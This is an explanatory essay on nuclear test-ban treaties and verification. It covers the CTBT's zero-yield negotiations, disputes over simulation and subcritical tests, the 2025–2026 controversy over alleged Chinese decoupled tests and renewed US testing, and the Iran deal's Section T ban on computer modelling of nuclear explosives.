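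The preamble does mention weapons development. It recognises that ending nuclear explosions, "by constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", is an effective measure of disarmament. This wording presents slower development as a result of ending explosions, and doesn't commit anyone to stop development by other means.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define "explosion" or set a minimum yield. The zero-yield reading, under which even the smallest self-sustaining chain reaction is illegal, is based on what governments told each other during the negotiations. That leaves room for argument over very small tests, which the United States has accused Russia and China of conducting.

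### How the negotiators reached zero

The negotiations opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. By September the delegates had a 95-page draft with more than a thousand pairs of brackets, each marking disputed words. Meanwhile, the nuclear powers were arguing over how large an explosion the treaty would still let them set off.

*Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, gives the yields each country was said to want, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy.

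| State | Yield it reportedly wanted to keep | Multiple of the US figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | 1 |
| Britain | 40 to 50 kg | 22 to 28 |
| Russia | up to 10 tons | about 5,600 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | about 56,000 to 167,000 |

China officially rejected any threshold but reportedly preferred one in the hundreds of tons if there had to be one. The American figure came from the limit for a type of safety test, and Washington called it "zero". Few delegations found this convincing, because they thought American laboratories were skilled enough to learn a good deal about weapon design from explosions of that size. Some non-nuclear states were nevertheless willing to overlook such tiny experiments if all five nuclear powers could agree on them.

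The nuclear powers had asked for other exemptions too. Britain and France wanted to keep the right to safety tests "in exceptional circumstances". The United States wanted an easy way to leave the treaty after ten years, because its Energy Department would vouch for the arsenal's reliability only for that long. The United States dropped this idea at the start of 1995, and Britain and France gave up their demand for safety tests in April.

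In May 1995 the parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely, after the nuclear powers had agreed to complete a test ban by the end of 1996. China tested a nuclear device within days. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France, which had not tested since 1991, would start again. The Pentagon took the opportunity to ask for tests with yields of up to 500 tons.

Public anger put France on the defensive, and on 10 August it became the first of the five to abandon a threshold. It accepted wording that Australia had proposed in March, which later became Article I. President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. He had received a study from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which concluded that tests below a kiloton would add little to confidence in the safety of the stockpile. China also wouldn't accept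 the American version of zero, so the alternative to a real zero was a much higher limit, and nobody could agree how high. Britain followed in September. China agreed in March 1996 that the ban on weapon tests would have no threshold, and Russia accepted the Australian text in May.

The United States, France and Britain accepted a zero-yield test ban on one condition. Each said it would interpret the treaty's escape clause, which lets a party withdraw to protect its "supreme national interests", as covering the safety and reliability of its weapons. This made simulation part of the bargain from the beginning, because if the laboratories could no longer vouch for an important warhead without a test, the president could take the United States out of the treaty.

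### France's last tests

France carried out six tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, fewer than the maximum of eight Chirac had announced. He presented them as the last France would need. They were meant to complete work on a new warhead, check existing weapons and, before the test ban, collect data for the simulation programme that would replace testing.

France used the tests to collect data for its simulation programme while its diplomats were agreeing to ban all future nuclear explosions. In response to the tests, Australia and South Pacific states imposed trade sanctions, and the United Nations passed resolutions condemning nuclear testing. The outcry also helped bring about the zero-yield ban.

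China carried out four tests between May 1995 and the end of the negotiations. The last took place on 29 July 1996, the day delegates returned to Geneva for the final session.

The French case is the best evidence for the suspicion, common among non-aligned countries, that the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing only when they expected to manage without it. The suspicion is probably fair, but the ban still required concessions. France had wanted to keep conducting explosions of 100 to 300 tons indefinitely, and gave them up.

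### India's objection

India had supported a test ban since Nehru's speech. Mistry found that India's statements from 1993 and 1994 called for a permanent, verifiable, zero-yield ban and did not mention subcritical experiments. India began asking for more after the NPT conference of May 1995, which extended that treaty indefinitely without setting a timetable for disarmament. India had never joined the NPT because it considered the division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" unjust, and it now tried to get a disarmament timetable through the test ban.

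In June 1995 India and Indonesia each proposed wording for a broader Article I. Indonesia's text cut the word "explosion" from the phrase "nuclear weapon test explosion", so the treaty would have banned any nuclear weapon test, explosive or not. India's text kept the word and added a ban on "any release of nuclear energy" produced by compressing nuclear material.

Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* describes India as wanting the word "explosion" dropped from the treaty, so that the ban would cover subcritical and laboratory tests and computer simulation. This is a fair account of India's aim, but Indonesia proposed the deletion. India's own formula could have covered subcritical experiments, which release a little nuclear energy, but not computer simulation, which releases none. Indonesia's wording might have covered simulation, but only if a calculation counts as a "test".

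Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador in Geneva, argued that the PTBT had driven testing underground, and she didn't want the CTBT to drive it into the laboratories of the countries that could afford them. In August 1996 she warned that subcritical testing, advanced computer simulation and work with lasers would lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). A ban on explosions alone would affect countries unequally, because a country with one test or none had little data to check its codes against.

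Iran's delegate, Sirous Nasseri, also objected that a treaty allowing simulations and subcritical tests wasn't comprehensive, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). Pakistan wanted a wider ban too, but was prepared to endorse the draft without one.

Mistry's analysis supports part of India's argument. A state content with a crude weapon might not need a test, so the CTBT would hardly constrain it. A state that wanted more advanced weapons would be badly constrained unless it already had test data and other ways to experiment. India had tested only once, in 1974, so in 1996 it was among the countries the treaty would constrain most.

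John Holum, who ran the US arms control agency, told the conference in January 1996 that without tests the nuclear powers couldn't confidently pursue ideas such as X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, or very small "micro-nukes". He said that keeping old designs safe was very different from developing new ones. The record since then favours Holum, since no nuclear power is publicly known to have deployed weapons of the kinds he listed. India's prediction of a fourth generation of weapons may still come true if the laboratories learn to rely less on old test data, as the National Academies committee wanted.

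### Two replies to India

One argument against a wider ban was that nobody could verify it. The CTBT's monitoring network, planned at 337 facilities, detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. A computer simulation produces none of these signals. Mistry concludes that even a ban on subcritical tests would require constant observation of possible test sites and laboratories, which would be extremely expensive and unacceptable to most governments. To verify a ban on simulation, inspectors would have to examine the programs themselves, which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets, and distinguish weapons codes from civilian programs that solve many of the same equations.

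Ghose answered that the limits of monitoring shouldn't decide what a treaty prohibits. This reversed India's earlier support for a verifiable treaty, but it had a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development of biological weapons and has no inspectorate. However, the Soviet Union joined that convention and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. The test ban treaty's zero-yield rule also fails the standard of verification that India's opponents set. A chain reaction equal to a few kilograms of TNT, inside a sealed vessel underground, may look much like a subcritical experiment from far away. The treaty bans the chain reaction but allows the subcritical experiment. Verification is therefore a strong reason for leaving out computer simulation, but a weaker one for leaving out subcritical tests.

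The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) lists objections that India's wording would put some civilian work in doubt, including attempts to produce fusion energy by firing lasers at fuel. India wanted to do such research itself and inserted the word "rapid" to protect civilian uses, but other delegations remained unconvinced.

There was also a political reason to leave simulation out. The nuclear powers would accept a ban on explosions only if they could maintain their weapons by other means. France, Britain and the United States refused to name curbs on weapon development as an aim of the treaty, and only reluctantly allowed the preamble to mention them as a consequence. In June 1996, thirteen non-aligned states proposed, without success, that the treaty "should end" the development and improvement of nuclear weapons. When the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of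 the Netherlands, presented his final draft in August, he said that the committee had reached "the very limits" of what it could negotiate.

I think this reply is the more persuasive of the two, because the record of the talks bears it out.

Each of the three Western powers gave up its threshold only after attaching the condition about the reliability of its weapons. Stockpile stewardship, the program meant to maintain that reliability, has cost more than some observers expected. The Acronym Institute's 1996 report called it partly a "crutch" that would soften the first effects of a ban, and predicted that it would lose money and credibility over time. Thirty years later, the United States is still buying larger computers for it. The program was also meant to help secure ratification, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

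### India's veto and the vote in New York

India probably turned against the treaty in the end for reasons other than the breadth of Article I. Mistry gives more weight to domestic politics around the May 1996 election and to the rule on entry into force. Britain, Russia and China, backed by Pakistan and Egypt, insisted that the treaty take effect only once every state able to test had joined. On 20 June Ghose announced that India wouldn't sign, and for the first time gave national security as a reason. Eight days later Ramaker produced a draft that made entry into force depend on 44 named states, including India. The Indian government saw this as an attempt to coerce it.

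The United States wanted no more bargaining, and its statement to the Conference on Disarmament on 1 August quoted Clinton's promise to support Ramaker's text "without change". The negotiators then changed the text for China, which wanted at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve any inspection. India was furious that they had done this for China but ignored Indian proposals, and it blocked the treaty.

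Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly instead, where no single state has a veto. On 10 September 1996 the assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. The Acronym Institute noted that several governments that voted in favour regretted that the treaty didn't deal properly with non-explosive testing. Shortly before the vote, India had told reporters that it wanted an end to all nuclear weapon development, "explosive-based or non-explosive based" (United Nations, 1996). Its UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said afterwards that the treaty was too small a step towards disarmament and that his government was prepared to stand alone (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996).

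In May 1998 India carried out a series of nuclear tests. Its government said the tests would provide data for computer simulation and subcritical experiments, the methods Ghose had objected to. It then offered to accept some of the CTBT's obligations. This does not refute her argument about unequal treatment, but it suggests that India objected to being at a disadvantage at least as much as it objected to the inequality itself.

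Several of the 44 states still haven't ratified, so the CTBT isn't in force. In the meantime, signatories have a weaker duty under the general law of treaties not to defeat the CTBT's object and purpose, unless they make clear that they no longer intend to join. Evans is persuaded by the argument that a nuclear explosion would breach this duty. Simulations wouldn't, since even the full treaty allows them.

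### The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons

Frustrated with the nuclear powers, a group of non-nuclear states wrote a treaty without them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states approved in July 2017 and which took effect in January 2021, forbids its parties to "develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile" nuclear weapons. Its ban on testing drops the word "explosion", a change Indonesia had wanted in 1995.

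This wording may not cover simulation. The first draft copied the CTBT's phrase, and the negotiators replaced it with the broader one, perhaps because they intended a broader ban. The legal scholar Marco Roscini had already argued that regional treaties with similar wording, such as the Latin American one of 1967, cover simulated and subcritical tests. But Ecuador and others asked for an explicit ban on subcritical tests and didn't get it. Sweden and Mexico wanted no clause on testing at all, for fear of undermining the CTBT. One can also argue that a "nuclear weapon" is a complete device, and that testing one means setting it off. Cuba declared when it ratified that the ban includes computer simulation, but its declaration doesn't bind the other parties. Evans concludes that nobody can be certain whether the ban covers simulation.

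Evans finds a stronger argument in the word "develop". During the negotiations, Austria took it to include research and design, and Ireland said explicitly that it would cover computer simulation. Some lawyers would limit the word to an advanced stage of work, by analogy with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Evans prefers the broad reading and concludes that the treaty closes the gap.

This argument is convincing for a new weapon, because designing one on a computer is development in any ordinary sense. Checking an old warhead less clearly counts as developing it, but the distinction hardly matters in practice, since the treaty bans its parties from possessing warheads at all. The treaty's main weakness is that no state with nuclear weapons has joined. When it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they never would.

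Parties to the treaty also promise not to help anyone, including states outside it, do what it prohibits. If "develop" covers simulation, a party that knowingly supplied a foreign weapons laboratory with computers for designing warheads would breach this promise.

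## The dispute over renewed nuclear testing since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because other countries had testing programmes. The United States had not set off a nuclear explosion for 33 years, and its laboratories vouched for the stockpile every year using simulations, old test records and subcritical experiments. The argument since then has been about whether China and Russia cheat on the test ban and whether simulation has made nuclear tests unnecessary.

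### What the order meant

Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, said within days that there would be no nuclear explosions. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports him as saying that people in Nevada should have "no worries" about seeing a mushroom cloud. Wright was describing subcritical experiments. The laboratories already conducted these and used supercomputers to compare the results with tests from before 1992, so on his account the president had ordered roughly what they were already doing.

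The State Department interpreted the order differently. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, spoke in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said the United States was ready to match such tests. According to Tandon's *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (2026), Yeaw ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions and left the timing to Trump.

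DiNanno told a Senate committee in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) cites an internal NNSA planning document from February that commits the agency to carrying out the president's directive before the end of 2028. The document could fit either Wright's reading or Yeaw's. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, and he complains that neither the White House nor NNSA will say what kind of test Trump wants.

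### The event of 22 June 2020

DiNanno mainly accused China of holding a yield-producing test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said that the Chinese military had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the blast, so that distant instruments record a weaker tremor. The United States and the Soviet Union both experimented with the method during the Cold War, according to Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

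Yeaw later supplied the seismic evidence, a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan recorded at 09:18 GMT. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

Robert Floyd heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the treaty's monitoring network from Vienna. On the day of DiNanno's speech, he said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February he added that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that CTBTO could not tell from the data what had caused them. Their published positions are about 60 km apart, but positions for such weak signals are imprecise. If Yeaw is right about a single explosion, one of the two events must have been something else. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered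 the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, suggests that there may have been two nuclear detonations.

Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, partly agreed with Yeaw. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding past rock, so the two produce different proportions of each kind of seismic wave. Dando told NPR that the proportions in this signal were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and the data came from one station, so he thought a natural event was still possible (OPB, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Even if it was an explosion, it could have been chemical rather than nuclear.

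Satellite images didn't settle the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nur, China's test site, from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but they note that the site is large and that a test in a tunnel might leave no visible trace. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searches that day's records for weak signals and gives three possibilities: the test was too small for the network to detect, the analysts in Vienna missed it, or it never happened.

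China and Russia have denied the accusations. According to *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ambassador Li Song said that Floyd's first statement showed the accusation to be "completely groundless". The statement doesn't show that, because the network can't reliably identify tests as small as the alleged one. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that neither Russia nor China had conducted any nuclear tests, according to Torre News' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*.

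The public evidence makes a small explosion plausible but gives very little indication of whether it was nuclear. US intelligence agencies have other sources, and Schneider says Yeaw claimed to have seen more than the seismic data. The US government hasn't published that material, so outsiders can't judge it.

### How small a test can the network see?

The CTBTO says its network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who supports renewed testing, objects that this figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the test.

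Kimball says US officials put the 2020 explosion at 10 tons. According to Schneider, Yeaw said the yield couldn't be determined from the seismic data because a cavity might have weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more. If the 10-ton estimate assumes no muffling, then muffling by a factor of 20 to 40 would mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons, which would match the size of test that DiNanno says China was preparing.

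| Yield in tons of TNT | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | The level at which Russia starts to count a nuclear test, according to Schneider |
| 10 | The 2020 explosion, according to the US officials whom Kimball cites |
| 200 to 400 | The same explosion, if a cavity had muffled it 20 to 40 times |
| 500 | The smallest explosion that CTBTO says its network can identify |
| About 15,000 | The Hiroshima bomb |

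The treaty bans every explosion in the table. In *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech at the United Nations in October, Kimball says that all five recognised nuclear powers accept this zero-yield reading. However, if Schneider is right about Russia's one-ton definition, a Russian official could in good faith deny that Russia had tested, even if it had done something the United States calls a test.

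Inspectors could go and look for other evidence, but only once the treaty is in force, and then only with the executive council's approval.

The United States has also been trying to improve detection by checking simulations against experiments. On 18 October 2023 NNSA set off chemical explosives equal to 16.3 tons of TNT in a Nevada tunnel, the first of a series. The researchers planned to compare computer models with the ground motion, sound, tracer gases and electromagnetic signals from the blasts, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). On 30 September 2026 the agency conducted another chemical blast, this time to learn how to recognise a decoupled explosion, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez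 wonder whether earlier experiments of this kind helped US analysts reinterpret the 2020 data, which might explain why DiNanno's statement was so much firmer than previous US reports.

### The case for testing

Supporters of testing worry first about what rivals may be learning. Schneider argues that even explosions below one ton help to show that a weapon is safe and reliable. He cites a declassified CIA report on Viktor Mikhaylov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, who wrote that such experiments were "far more useful" for Russian weapons development than subcritical ones. Schneider thinks explosions of hundreds of tons could let China test small battlefield weapons at or near full power and improve the compact warheads it needs for multiple-warhead missiles.

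Rodgers and Bermudez accept that China might have tested for such reasons, but they also suggest that it may have been checking that a warhead couldn't go off by accident, or learning how to detect other countries' hidden tests. It may also have had an accident, as the United States did in December 1957, when a safety test unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site.

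The other argument is that American codes are tuned to old tests and may be unreliable for the new designs that NNSA's present leadership wants. Schneider quotes the late Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, who said that in 1995 the laboratories asked for a limit below one kiloton so that they could check directly that the first stage of a weapon was working. JASON, the advisory group whose study Clinton had when he chose a limit of zero, also wrote that tests of up to 500 tons would let scientists study a critical step in that stage.

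This is compatible with JASON's advice that such tests are unnecessary, because small explosions can teach designers something useful without being needed to keep well-tested warheads safe. A test of a few hundred tons wouldn't check the prediction for a whole warhead many times more powerful, and Schneider concedes that such tests are worth much less than high-yield ones. If the United States tested only at the level it accuses China of using, its laboratories would get better data on one part of the problem but still depend on simulation for the rest.

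### The case against testing

The laboratories say they don't need explosive tests. In May 2024 Marvin Adams, then in charge of NNSA's weapons programmes, said the agency would carry out more subcritical experiments, "with no technical need for a return to underground nuclear explosive testing" (Executive Gov (2024)). Kimball reports that NNSA and the military command responsible for nuclear forces have repeated this since Trump's order. These statements deserve some weight, although officials have an interest in saying that their own programme works. The laboratories asked for small tests in 1995, when they thought they needed them, and the agency's recent statements don't help the president's case.

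A second objection is that testing would help other countries more than the United States. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the United States has the most advanced data and computer models in the world, and that its adversaries have far more to learn. They credit China with 64 tests, which is more than the usual count, but the United States has carried out over 16 times as many.

Schneider's evidence partly supports this objection. If Chinese designers would learn as much from tests of a few hundred tons as he says, a general return to testing would help them, because they could then test openly, more often and at higher yields. He would answer that China is testing anyway, so American restraint only leaves the United States behind. Which side is right depends largely on how many secret tests there have been and how large they were, and the public evidence is not enough to establish either.

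Russia might also resume testing. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Moscow would do so only if Washington did first, according to the Associated Press. Floyd told reporters in April that one test would set off a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped".

Whether simulation has made testing unnecessary therefore depends on the country and the weapon. The evidence is fairly good that it has for existing American warheads and for replacements that stay close to them. The case is weaker for a new American design that doesn't closely resemble any tested one, and weaker still for a country with only a few dozen old tests. India's ambassador made much the same point in 1996 when she complained that a ban on explosions alone would favour the states with the most data.

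### The treaty's standing in 2026

Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the CTBT to 179 ratifications and 188 signatures, according to the CTBTO. The treaty still isn't in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

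Countries have mostly obeyed the test ban treaty even though some nuclear states haven't ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* cites Floyd's count of more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, six of them by North Korea. Floyd would like China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, so that none of them has to go first. The Trump administration seems unlikely to agree. Yeaw called the treaty "a fig leaf" and said that Floyd should rethink his priorities if his staff couldn't detect small tests. Floyd can reply that the inspections meant for such cases are unavailable because states such as the United States haven't ratified the treaty.

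The parties to the NPT could have defended the moratorium at their review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026, but they adopted no final document. Many states opposed any resumption of testing and supported the CTBT, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The last draft of the document mentioned the risk that Russia, China or the United States would test again, according to a French analyst quoted by AFP in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The main obstacle was a dispute over Iran rather than testing. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. This was the third review conference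 in a row to fail, and the next is due in 2031.

Some proposals would reduce the suspicion without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, to confirm that no chain reaction took place. This would not detect undeclared experiments. Rodgers and Bermudez propose visits to the three countries' test sites and an agreed definition of a nuclear test. If Trump insists on testing, they would rather the powers openly allowed and monitored very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, than tested in secret without limits. This would legalise tests that the CTBT bans. According to Schneider, the Pentagon favoured the same limit in 1993.

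## The Iran nuclear deal's ban on computer models of nuclear explosives

In July 2015 Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers, as part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal it made with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Those countries lifted sanctions, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, most of which concern uranium and plutonium. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years (a weapon needs about 90%) and to cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from 19,000 to 6,100. Sullivan (2026), in *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*, writes that the purpose was to lengthen the time Iran would need to make a bomb from two or three months to a year.

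The ban on simulation is in Annex I, Section T of the deal, which the UN Security Council (2015) attached to its resolution endorsing the agreement. Section T lists four activities that Iran will not engage in, beginning with "Designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices." The other three concern explosives equipment, instruments for recording explosions, and neutron sources. Under the clause on models, Iran could not write a weapons code, get one from another country, or run one it already had. The ban has no end date, unlike the 15-year cap on enrichment.

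Iran could ask the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, to approve the explosives equipment and the recording instruments for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. Section T has no such procedure for computer models. That makes sense for a complete model of a bomb, which has hardly any civilian use. But many programs that would help build such a model do have civilian uses, and Iran had no reason to tell anyone about those programs.

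In 1996 the negotiators of the CTBT refused to include any similar ban on computer modeling that would apply to all states. Section T of the Iran deal applied only to Iran, which the other parties suspected of weapons work. Five of the six powers that negotiated the deal with Iran maintain their own nuclear weapons without explosive tests.

### What the IAEA found

The ban grew out of an IAEA investigation into possible weapons work in Iran. The IAEA (2011) listed twelve areas of concern in a report to its governing board. The report mentions all four activities that Section T later banned.

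The most serious evidence on modelling came from two governments, which the IAEA did not name. They supplied information about studies that Iran had allegedly run in 2008 and 2009. The agency saw the results and could not think of a use for them other than a nuclear explosive. Another government had reported that in 1997 Iranian representatives asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for training in relevant calculations. Iran replied in 2008 that nothing supported this claim. There were also reports that an Iranian defence organisation had planned a calculation centre in 2005 and asked a university for help. The IAEA's own search of the scientific literature found papers by Iranian researchers, but the methods in them are also common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research.

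Outsiders could check the published papers but not the intelligence. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) called the sourcing for work after 2003 "thin". The IAEA answered such doubts in its report by saying that information from many independent sources agreed on the technical content, the people and the dates. It also admitted that it knew much less about the period after 2003, when the two governments said the most worrying studies took place.

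Iran rejected the whole account. A rebuttal reproduced in Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* dismissed the evidence as "fake information" that the IAEA had added under American pressure. Iran had earlier disputed a separate set of documents, on a missile payload, by arguing that electronic files are easy to fabricate. The IAEA thought those documents too numerous and complex to be forgeries. But the objection is harder to dismiss for simulation than for most weapons work, because a simulation may leave only electronic files.

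On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and the six powers concluded the deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a separate timetable for settling these questions by the end of the year. The negotiators therefore wrote Section T before the agency had finished its investigation. Iran sent written explanations in August, the IAEA sent back questions in September, and experts from the two sides met in Iran on seven days that autumn.

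Iran denied that anyone in the country had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device. It said that some of the university papers were based on one person's doctoral work, and in April 2015 it had shown the IAEA the thesis. The IAEA compared Iran's published papers with the information from governments and found matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions and other parameters. This is probably the best evidence of modelling, because it connects secret information to papers Iranians had published, although a forger could also have copied from those papers. Iran refused to discuss its modelling of conventional explosives because it said the work was military.

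The IAEA concluded in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (December 2015) that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The agency described the calculations as "incomplete and fragmented" and accepted that some of the related modelling could be used for conventional weapons.

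Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* disputed press reports that Iran had been designing a weapon until 2009. It argued that fragmentary modelling would be necessary for a weapon but not enough for a design. Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* complained that the IAEA had only repeated its 2011 evidence on most of the twelve issues, because Iran had disclosed so little. Both points are fair. On modelling, the IAEA had gained some further information from governments and the matching texts, but no admission and no code. Its board closed the investigation anyway, which cleared the way for the deal to take effect in January 2016.

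### How an inspector could check the promise

The investigation gives some idea of what inspectors can do with documents, interviews and visits. Documents gave the IAEA its matching texts. Interviews also helped the agency check whether a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran. It traced and met him, and confirmed by three separate routes, including his own account, that he was there from about 1996 to 2002. Inspectors might find whoever wrote a weapons code in the same way, but someone still living in Iran could hardly speak freely without the government's consent.

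Site visits work much better for physical experiments than for computing. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a chamber for explosive experiments in a building at Parchin, a military complex. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. After the agency asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed workers altering the building, demolishing five others nearby and scraping the ground. IAEA officials found no chamber when they entered the building in September 2015. But samples from the site contained no trace of the chemicals Iran had described, and older images supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder there. The agency said the alterations had seriously undermined its work, but it could still cast doubt on Iran's account after more than three years of them. An operator can wipe a computer or remove its disks in an afternoon, and satellites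 would not detect it.

The deal contained a procedure for visiting undeclared places. If the IAEA had concerns about "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", it first had to explain them and ask Iran for clarification, and it could request access if the answer was unsatisfactory. The two sides then had 14 days to agree, the Joint Commission had 7 more to advise on a solution, and Iran had 3 to carry it out, for a total of 24 days from the request. Uranium can leave traces for longer than that, but files can easily be deleted in that time.

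Five of the commission's eight votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could have outvoted Iran, Russia and China. Once the United States left, the other four would have been one vote short.

Inspectors could check Iran's enrichment work without first suspecting a violation. Iran had to give them an inventory of centrifuge parts, which they could count and number, and let them into the Natanz enrichment plant every day if they asked. Section T did not require Iran to declare any computers, codes or programmers. The deal also did not include checks based on chips or data centre records, which are a more recent idea.

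In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017), former weapons inspector David Albright and Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed handling all four banned activities the way inspectors handled enrichment. Iran would describe its capabilities in each area in writing, the IAEA would establish a baseline, and inspectors would then make routine visits, including to military sites, without having to accuse Iran of anything. They treated the ban like ordinary safeguards, under which inspectors check that a state doesn't misuse equipment it is allowed to have.

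This would have worked well for high-speed cameras, because an inspector can find a camera and ask what the laboratory does with it. It would have worked less well for models, because Iran would presumably have declared that it had none, and inspectors would then have had to establish that no computer in the country held one. Albright and Heinonen's examples of possible breaches all concern explosives equipment, cameras and other instruments, not computer models.

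### The dispute of 2017

Section T doesn't mention the IAEA. According to Radio Farda, Russia concluded from this that the agency had no authority to police the section, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany disagreed. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, told reporters in November 2017 that the agency's mandate "does not authorize inspections under Section T" and that anyone with questions could take them to the Joint Commission (TASS).

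The Western reading fits the text better. As Albright and Heinonen pointed out, the Security Council had asked the IAEA to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments for as long as those commitments lasted. The access procedure also covered any activity inconsistent with the deal, and a banned simulation is clearly inconsistent with it.

The agency also lacked a way to learn which sites were suspicious, and without one a right to visit them was of little use. When a Reuters reporter asked whether the agency could verify Section T, its head, Yukiya Amano, said, "Our tools are limited." In the interview, carried in VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017), he said that Iran had committed itself to declarations, safeguards or access elsewhere in the deal, but that he saw no such commitment in this section. He wanted the parties to discuss it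 and thought clearer definitions would help.

The argument came at a bad time for the deal. President Trump had to decide by mid-October whether to certify it again, Iranian officials were ruling out inspections of military bases, and the US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, was calling for them. Haley said that the deal could have meaning only if the parties shared "a common understanding of its terms" (Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017)). She had a point about Section T. Amano repeated that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments and that short-notice inspections were going smoothly. Opponents of the deal could thus use Section T, which inspectors could barely check, to discredit the limits that they were checking successfully.

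The IAEA reported very little under Section T. Albright and Heinonen found no reference to it in the quarterly reports from January 2016 to March 2017. In June 2017 the agency added one sentence to say that it was still verifying Iran's other commitments, "including those set out in Sections D, E, S and T". It didn't explain what this involved. Inspectors may have visited laboratories, or they may only have read published papers.

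### From withdrawal to war

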